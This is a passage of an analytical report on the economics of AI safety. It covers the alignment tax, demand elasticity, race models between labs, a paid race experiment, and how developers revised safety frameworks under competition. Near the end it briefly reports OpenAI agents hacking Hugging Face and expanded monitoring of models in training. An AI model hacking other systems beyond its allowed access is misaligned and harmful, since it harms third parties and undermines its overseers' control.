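Overhead can also be expressed as the time falling prices take to offset it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, or about 25% per month. At that rate, falling prices offset a 1% cost increase in a day and a 23.7% increase in about three weeks. These estimates are too optimistic for a company selling its newest model, because the price of a closed model usually stays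 constant while it is on sale, and the cheapest offers at an older level of quality come from newer, smaller models.

### How buyers respond to price

How much a model developer loses by charging a higher price depends on how many customers leave. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. In an early analysis, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin listed the effect of price among the open questions. Demirer and colleagues then estimated the elasticity with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection.

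A simple comparison of prices and sales is misleading because better models are both more expensive and more popular. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by using open models, which many companies host at different prices. They had 32,539 observations, each recording how many tokens one company sold of one model on one day, and they estimated

$$\log Q_{imt} = \beta \log P_{imt} + \text{controls}$$

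where Q is the number of tokens that company i sold of model m on day t, P is the price, and β is the elasticity. The controls include speed, response time and how much text the service accepts at once.

The elasticity was −0.55 with an adjustment only for the date, and −1.08 when sales were compared only within the same model. The version that Demirer and colleagues trust most also removes lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, so it measures how a host's sales change when its price moves relative to other hosts' prices for the same model. That version gave an elasticity of −1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

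In the coding example, an elasticity of −1.11 means that the 0.5% price rise reduces sales by about 0.6% and the 11.9% rise reduces them by about 12%. The developer's gross profit falls by the same percentages, because passing on the cost leaves the profit per token unchanged.

These figures probably overstate the losses for a company like Anthropic, because a customer who leaves one host of an open model can get exactly the same model from another, while a closed model has no identical substitute. OpenRouter also chooses the host automatically for some customers, partly by price, so the estimate reflects its software as well as people's choices. However, firms may need months to change suppliers or redesign a product, so an estimate based on daily price changes could miss some losses.

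### How buyers respond to quality

Demirer and colleagues also compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A model that scored one point higher cost 3.9% more on average, and between 2.9% and 5.2% more with various adjustments. On the same index, Opus took over about 8% of Fable 5's tasks, though Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in it. If Opus scored 25 percentage points lower than Fable would have on those tasks, the index would fall by two points. That corresponds to a price about 8% lower, a far larger loss than the 0.5% from classifier overhead.

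The 8% is a rough guide at best. The index alone explains only a tenth of the variation in price between models, and buyers want different things. In late 2025, the models used for programming averaged 51 points on the index, while those used for translation averaged 32. Losing two points at the frontier won't matter to a translator who already chooses a cheap, weaker model, but a biologist whose questions all go to Opus loses much more than that.

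A late release can also shorten a model's time in the lead. The leading model on OpenRouter usually keeps its position for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed in February. A model that would have led for four months loses a quarter of that time if it arrives a month late and its rivals arrive on time. But not all customers move to the best model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o. More than half of the firms using Microsoft's cloud service relied on a single model in a given month. A short delay may therefore slow a developer's growth without driving away many existing customers.

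### Customers who pay for reliability

Some buyers pay much more for something that benchmarks don't measure. Open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same index score, but in December 2025 they supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again put the discount at about 90% in a 2026 version of the study. Brand reputation, privacy and customer support may explain why so many buyers still choose closed models. OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, *State of AI* (2026), found that companies with critical tasks pay high prices and that many users will pay more for quality or stability, while hobbyists move to cheaper models.

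None of this research isolates safety. A company may pay more for a model that rarely breaks down, keeps data private and ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page, which all protect the company. It gains less from a classifier that stops other customers from designing a pathogen. The premium shows that developers don't compete only on price and test scores, which matters for economic models in which customers reward safety. But it can't be attributed to safeguards against misuse. The public evidence of what customers want from those safeguards is mostly about false alarms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents changes to the safeguards as a response to customer feedback, alongside a lower price.

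### Which cost is largest

Computing overhead is the smallest drawback of safeguards that developers have measured, at about 1% for Anthropic's current type of classifier. The refusal rate for ordinary sensitive questions is also below 1% on Anthropic's test. The largest drawback is the capability customers lose when safeguards mistake technical work for misuse. That loss was equivalent to about a month of progress on Terminal-Bench, and it mainly affects scientists, security specialists and some programmers.

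The loss from delay is probably even larger when a developer holds back a whole model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. At the pace of Fable's progress on Terminal-Bench, a three-month delay would be equivalent to losing 15 points, about three times what Fable 5.1 lost to its safeguards. Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 with imprecise safeguards also suggests that delay is the larger loss, since the company chose to inconvenience some of its customers in June rather than make all of them wait.

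## Economic models of competing AI developers

Whether an alignment tax pushes a developer to weaken its safeguards depends on what its rivals do, how much a lead is worth and who bears the losses from accidents. Game theory can be used to study these factors together. In most of the models below, developers settle into a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could gain by changing only its own choice. Most predict that competition reduces safety, but one predicts that it raises spending on safety.

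### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, and safety lowers the score:

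$$\text{score} = c - s$$

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Complete safety always subtracts one point in this model, so the alignment tax is large when µ is small. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. The effect of the tax is easier to see if capability is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that complete safety subtracts t = 1/µ points. A tax of 0.5 is then half the largest possible capability gap between two teams.

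Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by tε. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains tεse. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when

$$s = \frac{1}{2te}$$

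In this version of the model, with an enmity of 1 and a tax of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Lowering the tax to 1 reduces that chance to 50%. With a tax of 0.5 or less, both teams choose complete safety, because cutting corners would gain them too little to justify the risk.

The result changes if teams know more. The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1.

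| Tax t | Disaster risk if capabilities are unknown | If each team knows only its own | If both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, but it can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, it chooses complete safety only if its lead is at least as large as the whole alignment tax. If complete safety took three months and the leader were one month ahead, it would choose a safety level of one third. Teams that don't know how close the race is have less reason to reduce safety.

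Adding teams usually increases the danger. When capabilities are unknown, the number of teams n replaces the 2 in the formula, so the risk depends on the product of the tax, the number of teams and the enmity. At a tax of 0.5, two teams would be safe, but five would face a 60% chance of disaster. Adding teams can reduce the risk when the tax is small and each team knows only its own capability. At a tax of 0.1, the risk then falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

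Reducing enmity makes the race safer. Bova and colleagues studied a windfall clause, an agreement that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. If the winner donates half, and teams consider the donated money 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.63. The leader with a one-month lead and a three-month tax would then choose a safety level of 0.53 instead of 0.33.

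No experiment has measured t, the alignment tax in this economic model. Fable 5.1's classifiers left it about a month behind on one benchmark, but they fall far short of making it completely safe, so that delay is not an estimate of t.

### When restraint becomes a collective-action problem

A high alignment tax doesn't create a race to the bottom if customers, courts or regulators punish unsafe products heavily enough. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't compete by skipping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggest that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

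These incentives are weaker for AI. Buyers, developers and regulators all have trouble judging how safe a model is. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A catastrophe could also cost more than a company can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit may deter it too little. Responsible development then becomes a collective-action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful.

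The following invented payoffs show how a penalty can change this:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 12 | 4 |

The company earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and each earns 4, instead of the 10 each would earn if both were careful. Suppose a company that cuts corners expects to pay 3 in damages, which lowers its payoff to 9 if its rival is careful and 1 if it isn't. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful earns 10p on average and cutting corners earns 1 + 8p. The company will therefore be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. With the penalty, trust between the companies can lead both to be careful, though a company that expects its rival to cut corners will still do the same.

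Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. A later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If coming second is only a small disadvantage, a developer loses little by taking extra time for safety.

### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Developers can buy more safety as well as more capability, so cheaper computing power could make a race safer or more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that divide their computing power between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its performance p and safety s are

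$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

where X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power it spends on each, and s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. The exponents α and β set how fast safety and performance grow with computing power, and A and B are constants. The alignment tax enters through θ. If θ is 1.5, raising performance by 1% lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by about 1.5% unless the developer also spends more on safety.

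If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending raises a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 19% when θ is 0.5 and lowers them by 16% when θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found that among identical developers, more expensive computing power improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on chips would therefore improve safety if safety gets much harder to achieve as models improve, and would otherwise reduce it.

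A small subsidy to one developer can reduce safety, because the recipient spends more on performance and its rival spends less on safety to keep up. A very large subsidy can make disaster almost impossible, because the rival can no longer compete and the recipient can afford to spend heavily on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning stays the same however capable the winning system is. Even subsidising the more cautious developer often makes a disaster more likely if it is only slightly more cautious than its rival.

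These subsidies lower the price of computing power whatever the recipient uses it for, so the results don't apply to a grant that pays only for safety work. Jensen and colleagues also couldn't solve their equations exactly, so they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values and reported the patterns that held in every case they tested, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

### Why racing labs don't accept another month of delay

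Developers may lose more from delay than from anything their safeguards do to a released model, as discussed in the previous section. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast labs choose to advance AI during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses the share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each lab always spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

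A lab with a larger research share reaches the end of the takeoff sooner but with less safety knowledge, which raises the chance of a catastrophe at any given time. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the future profits of all of them. The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5.

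Gan calls the smallest reduction in hazard that would persuade a lab to accept another month of delay its hurdle. For N racing labs, it is

$$\text{hurdle} = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the sensitivity of the contest to a head start (0.075) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The formula comes from comparing what a lab loses and gains by slowing down alone. A month's delay costs it 0.25% because its profits arrive later, and another 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize falls. But it controls only a third of the hazard, so its delay brings only a third of the safety that a month's delay by all three labs would bring. It therefore slows down only if a month of delay by everyone would reduce the total hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

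If all three labs had to follow a common rule, slowing down wouldn't change their relative positions or lose any of them the prize. Their delay would also reduce the whole hazard. The hurdle would then be just the discount rate, 0.25%. The table shows how the outcome changes when Gan removes the contest, the failure to count other labs' share of the hazard, or both. The 37 months in the second row come from applying Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff.

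| Situation | Hurdle (% per month) | Research share (%) | Takeoff (months) | Risk of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest lowers the risk only from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the same difference. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the contest and the undercounting of hazard multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much safety to make up for every loss from delay, including the lower chance of winning the prize.

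### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describe a scenario rather than a finding. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then set the contest sensitivity to produce that share. The discount rate and the shared hazard explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3% hurdle, so the fitting procedure assigns the other 7.5 to the contest. If real labs move fast for another reason, such as revenue from customers or a belief that the risk is low, this method would wrongly attribute their speed to the prize.

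The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed to 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the difference if removed first, 20% if removed second, and 44% on average. If the risk is below about 12%, no value for contest sensitivity can reproduce the assumed research share, because labs would move at least that fast without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5–10%, though they don't ask about a takeoff at full speed.

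The 69 months also depend on an extreme policy, a research share of 0.06%, which almost stops capability research. The takeoff still finishes because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%.

The model also covers two weaker policies. If only one lab adopts the common rule's research share, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs use part of the extra safety to go faster, raising their research share to 75%, the most the rule allows. The White House accord that major AI companies signed in September 2026 requires audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

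Gan also finds that adding labs leads each one to devote a larger share of its computing power to research, if the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. With two labs, the share would be 11%, and with four it would be 95%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly model firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes the resulting AI more dangerous.

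Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find a critical number of firms above which all of them race to build human-level AI, even though each expects to be worse off for achieving it. They race because dropping out doesn't protect a firm from the danger if its rivals continue. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it also makes the technology more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Mergers, limits on resources, or a cautious public competitor can therefore improve safety in some markets.

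### When developers can watch and respond

In Gan's model, labs choose one research share and keep it, but real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a catastrophe that ends both firms' profits can occur. Firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by staying at the threshold.

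The alignment tax in this model is 1 − g, the fraction of its top speed that a firm gives up by staying safe. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\,\alpha$$

When λ is below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so pacing can't last. When λ is above the upper cutoff, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so constant racing is not an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. Both firms would prefer to pace there, but neither can cause the switch from racing by slowing down alone.

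Suppose α is 0.6 per year, β is 0.4 and the hazard is 0.15. The size of the tax alone can then decide the outcome:

| Speed given up to stay safe | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.48 | Racing |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.12 | Pacing |

Faster safety research can make restraint profitable for competitors, which is a reason to reduce the tax in addition to the performance saved. This result is more hopeful than Gan's, in which labs responded to better safety by speeding up. But firms already far above the safety threshold may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

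The two models also differ from *Racing to the Precipice* on how information about a rival's progress affects firms. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once, and knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In the two models, a firm that sees its rival start racing can race too, and that threat discourages the rival from starting. Secrecy weakens the threat. If firms pace at half of top speed and a new AI system stays hidden for six months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. In the middle range of risk, pacing may survive only if this hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

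### A market in which competition increases safety spending

All of these models treat safety as something that helps a developer's rivals. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers products that lose value to customers when the products fail. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to make such accidents rarer.

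An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. Each agency counts that business as a gain, although most of it is a transfer from the others. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their combined profit. The same business-stealing motive makes Gan's labs race, but here it encourages safety instead of speed.

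The effect can be large. Suppose accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and the provider does little safety training itself. Under Tsoy's formulas, two competing agencies would then choose a safety level 15% above the one that maximises their combined profit, and five would choose one 53% above it.

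However, adding competitors can reduce safety. In the same example, each of the five agencies sells less than each of the two did, so it saves less money by preventing accidents, and its safety level is 17% lower. Tsoy's result that competing firms spend more than coordinating ones would doesn't imply that a more crowded market is always safer.

The provider may spend too little on safety training, because the training helps every agency but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through the access fees it negotiates. The provider corresponds to the AI developers in the other models. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it can't show whether competition between developers would make them safer.

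Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the model less useful. Tsoy treats any alignment tax as part of the agencies' fixed costs, so an agency never has to choose between a safer chatbot and a better one. The LoRA and NSPO experiments suggest this assumption is a reasonable approximation for some kinds of safety training, but it is a poor one for classifiers that block legitimate biology questions.

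### The assumptions that reverse the effect of competition

The most important difference between these models is who bears the harm. Tsoy's agencies bear the harm from their own accidents, while each of Gan's labs takes account of only a third of the hazard it adds. If each of Gan's labs took account of all the hazard it adds, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%, even with no change in the competition between them. The labs would still consider only profits lost by the labs, though most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

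Safety also has to be visible to customers before it can attract them. If customers in the travel example noticed only a quarter of the accidents, and no regulator penalised the others, preventing accidents would save the agencies only a quarter as much. Their safety level would fall by half, even with the same number of competitors and the same technology.

An alignment tax puts more pressure on safeguards when a small lead wins most of the market. In Tsoy's model, agencies that fall slightly behind lose a few sales, but the losers in *Racing to the Precipice* get nothing. Halving the contest sensitivity in Gan's model lowers the research share from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. Today's market looks closer to Tsoy's in this respect, since leads on OpenRouter are usually short. Developers might still race if they expect a future system to give its owner a lasting lead.

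These conditions can differ between safeguards in the same product. A safeguard against invented facts protects the customer, whereas one against designing pathogens mostly protects other people. The models therefore predict that competition will weaken misuse safeguards before it weakens reliability, even if both have the same alignment tax.

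## Behaviour under competition in an experiment and in AI companies

Economic models show what competing developers would do if they consistently followed their interests, but real people and companies may behave differently. Evidence of their actual behaviour comes from an experiment in which paid participants ran a simplified AI race, and from the public record of AI companies. Both suggest that safety decisions depend partly on what rivals do, but neither isolates the effect of competition.

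### A race between paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, so the alignment tax was a third of a player's speed. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which gives nine rounds on average.

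Players also earned a few points in every round. Each got 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe, and choosing Unsafe earned a player 1.4 more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who chose Unsafe in every round.

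The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules, and how often players in each group chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe round against a Safe rival | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

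In the 60% and 90% groups, two players who always chose Unsafe would both be much worse off than two who always chose Safe. But a single Unsafe round was enough to beat a Safe rival, and it carried little risk even in the 90% group. A small lead won the whole prize, and the economic models predict the most pressure on safety under that condition.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data from 338 participants supported neither prediction. The small change in the fourth column of the table may explain why the maximum risk had so little effect.

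The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. Its players chose Unsafe significantly more often in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. In the 10% group, 69% of players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

### What Unsafe choices followed

When their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move, the chance would be about 65% after an Unsafe move.

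The effect was weaker in the type of statistical model the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being consistently riskier than others. In that model, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than reactions to the rival's last move.

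The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. The difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates are reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

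The researchers attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind, but the rules of the game could explain it more simply. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 points per round without risk. A company that cuts corners because it is behind, however, can still cause an accident and face a lawsuit.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players either always make the same choice or copy the rival's last move. At a maximum risk of 90%, its only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so neither ever chooses Unsafe. The participants, however, chose Unsafe more than half the time.

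### What the experiment leaves out

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less safe. Choosing Safe slowed every player by a third, so it also can't show whether a smaller alignment tax would have led to safer choices. A better test would include some players with no rival, vary the speed lost, and have a computer choose the rival's moves at random, so that no earlier event could have influenced both players' choices.

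The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk. Harm to outsiders could make people more careful if they care about others, or less careful if they count only their own losses, as the labs in Gan's model do. Unlike a company's managers, players had no customers, regulators, lawyers or staff who might object, no reputation to protect beyond a single race, and no way to negotiate. Managers also have far more at stake than the players' £2.

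### Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will require. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

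Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, and it also reported another change. OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing any model it rated above medium risk. The revised *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

Google DeepMind had already included a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

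These clauses resemble the players' habit of copying a rival's Unsafe move, but a developer could want such a clause even if it didn't fear losing customers. Suppose its safeguards stop 100 people from getting dangerous help. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, 80 of them might get the same help there. The developer's safeguards would then keep only 20 people from getting that help, although the alignment tax hasn't changed. Spending the money on another safety measure might do more good. But if two developers both reason this way, each can use the other's weak safeguards to justify its own.

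A clause of this kind allows a company to weaken its safeguards but does not itself weaken them. OpenAI's promise of a public acknowledgement is useful because any adjustment under the clause should then leave a record.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), changed that promise by separating what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by well-resourced states is now among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which the least careful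 developers would set the pace if a careful one paused.

In some ways the change was smaller than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the earlier policy already had an escape clause in case a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards, and that the new one lowered no safeguard already in use. But Anthropic used to start with demanding requirements that it could relax if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts with easier ones and will go further if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, because the easier requirements then apply.

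The new policy contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to show that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes the lead is significant.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay until it does.
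- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first promise resembles the scenario in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it made the revision because tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition". Semafor reported that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow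 down alone unless regulators were involved.

Anthropic dropped the promise because of the expected burden of future safeguards, above all the delay they might require, rather than the alignment tax measured so far. It wrote in the announcement that it had introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which include the classifiers, on its own and "at reasonable costs".

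Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts the old policy's design flaws first in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not believe that Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements. A strict promise can make risk assessments less honest if keeping it would do the company too much harm.

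This explanation overlaps with competition, because a pause would do much less damage to Anthropic if its rivals paused too. But Karnofsky doesn't think the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would prefer mutual restraint. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, an industry-wide pause would require an outside rule, because greater trust between companies wouldn't be enough.

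Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that Anthropic's requirements had changed somewhat when they became inconvenient. One earlier revision could fit that description. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first put its stricter security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the dangers in question didn't depend much on such theft. Karnofsky adds that protecting against these insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. That shortage of time could have come from competition or from a deadline the company had set itself.

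Anthropic can still pause after dropping the promise, and in April 2026 it added wording to make clear that it may do so whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

### Shorter and less frequent testing

A developer can also reduce delay by testing less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with months previously. The Decoder linked this reporting to OpenAI's new framework, which came out shortly afterwards and relies more on automated tests. OpenAI responded that automation had allowed a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

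Both accounts could be true. A shorter schedule doesn't mean less testing if software can run in three days the tests that used to take people a month. But experts discover some dangerous abilities only after spending weeks with a model, and automated tests detect only what their designers thought to look for. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. Better measures would be how many tests OpenAI ran, how many hours experts spent on each model, and how many serious problems were discovered only after release.

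In October 2024, Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It had also completed its latest round three days late. The change saved staff time, but its effect on the quality of testing is unclear, and competition may not have been a factor.

### A slower August and a shelved model

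Developers have also accepted avoidable delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks in August. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company hadn't said when it would resume. Many other experiments with its Astra models had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure computers.

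OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models in training, which adds an estimated 20% or so to the computation being monitored. Anthropic's classifiers add far less, about 1% to the computation used to answer customers. But the 20% applies only to the monitored work. If that work used 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring would add 6% to the total.

Several things besides concern for the public can explain OpenAI's decision to slow down, though competition can't easily explain it. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during the development of such a model. A model that can break into other companies can also attack its own developer, so OpenAI was partly protecting itself. TechSpot notes that the announcement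 came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down.

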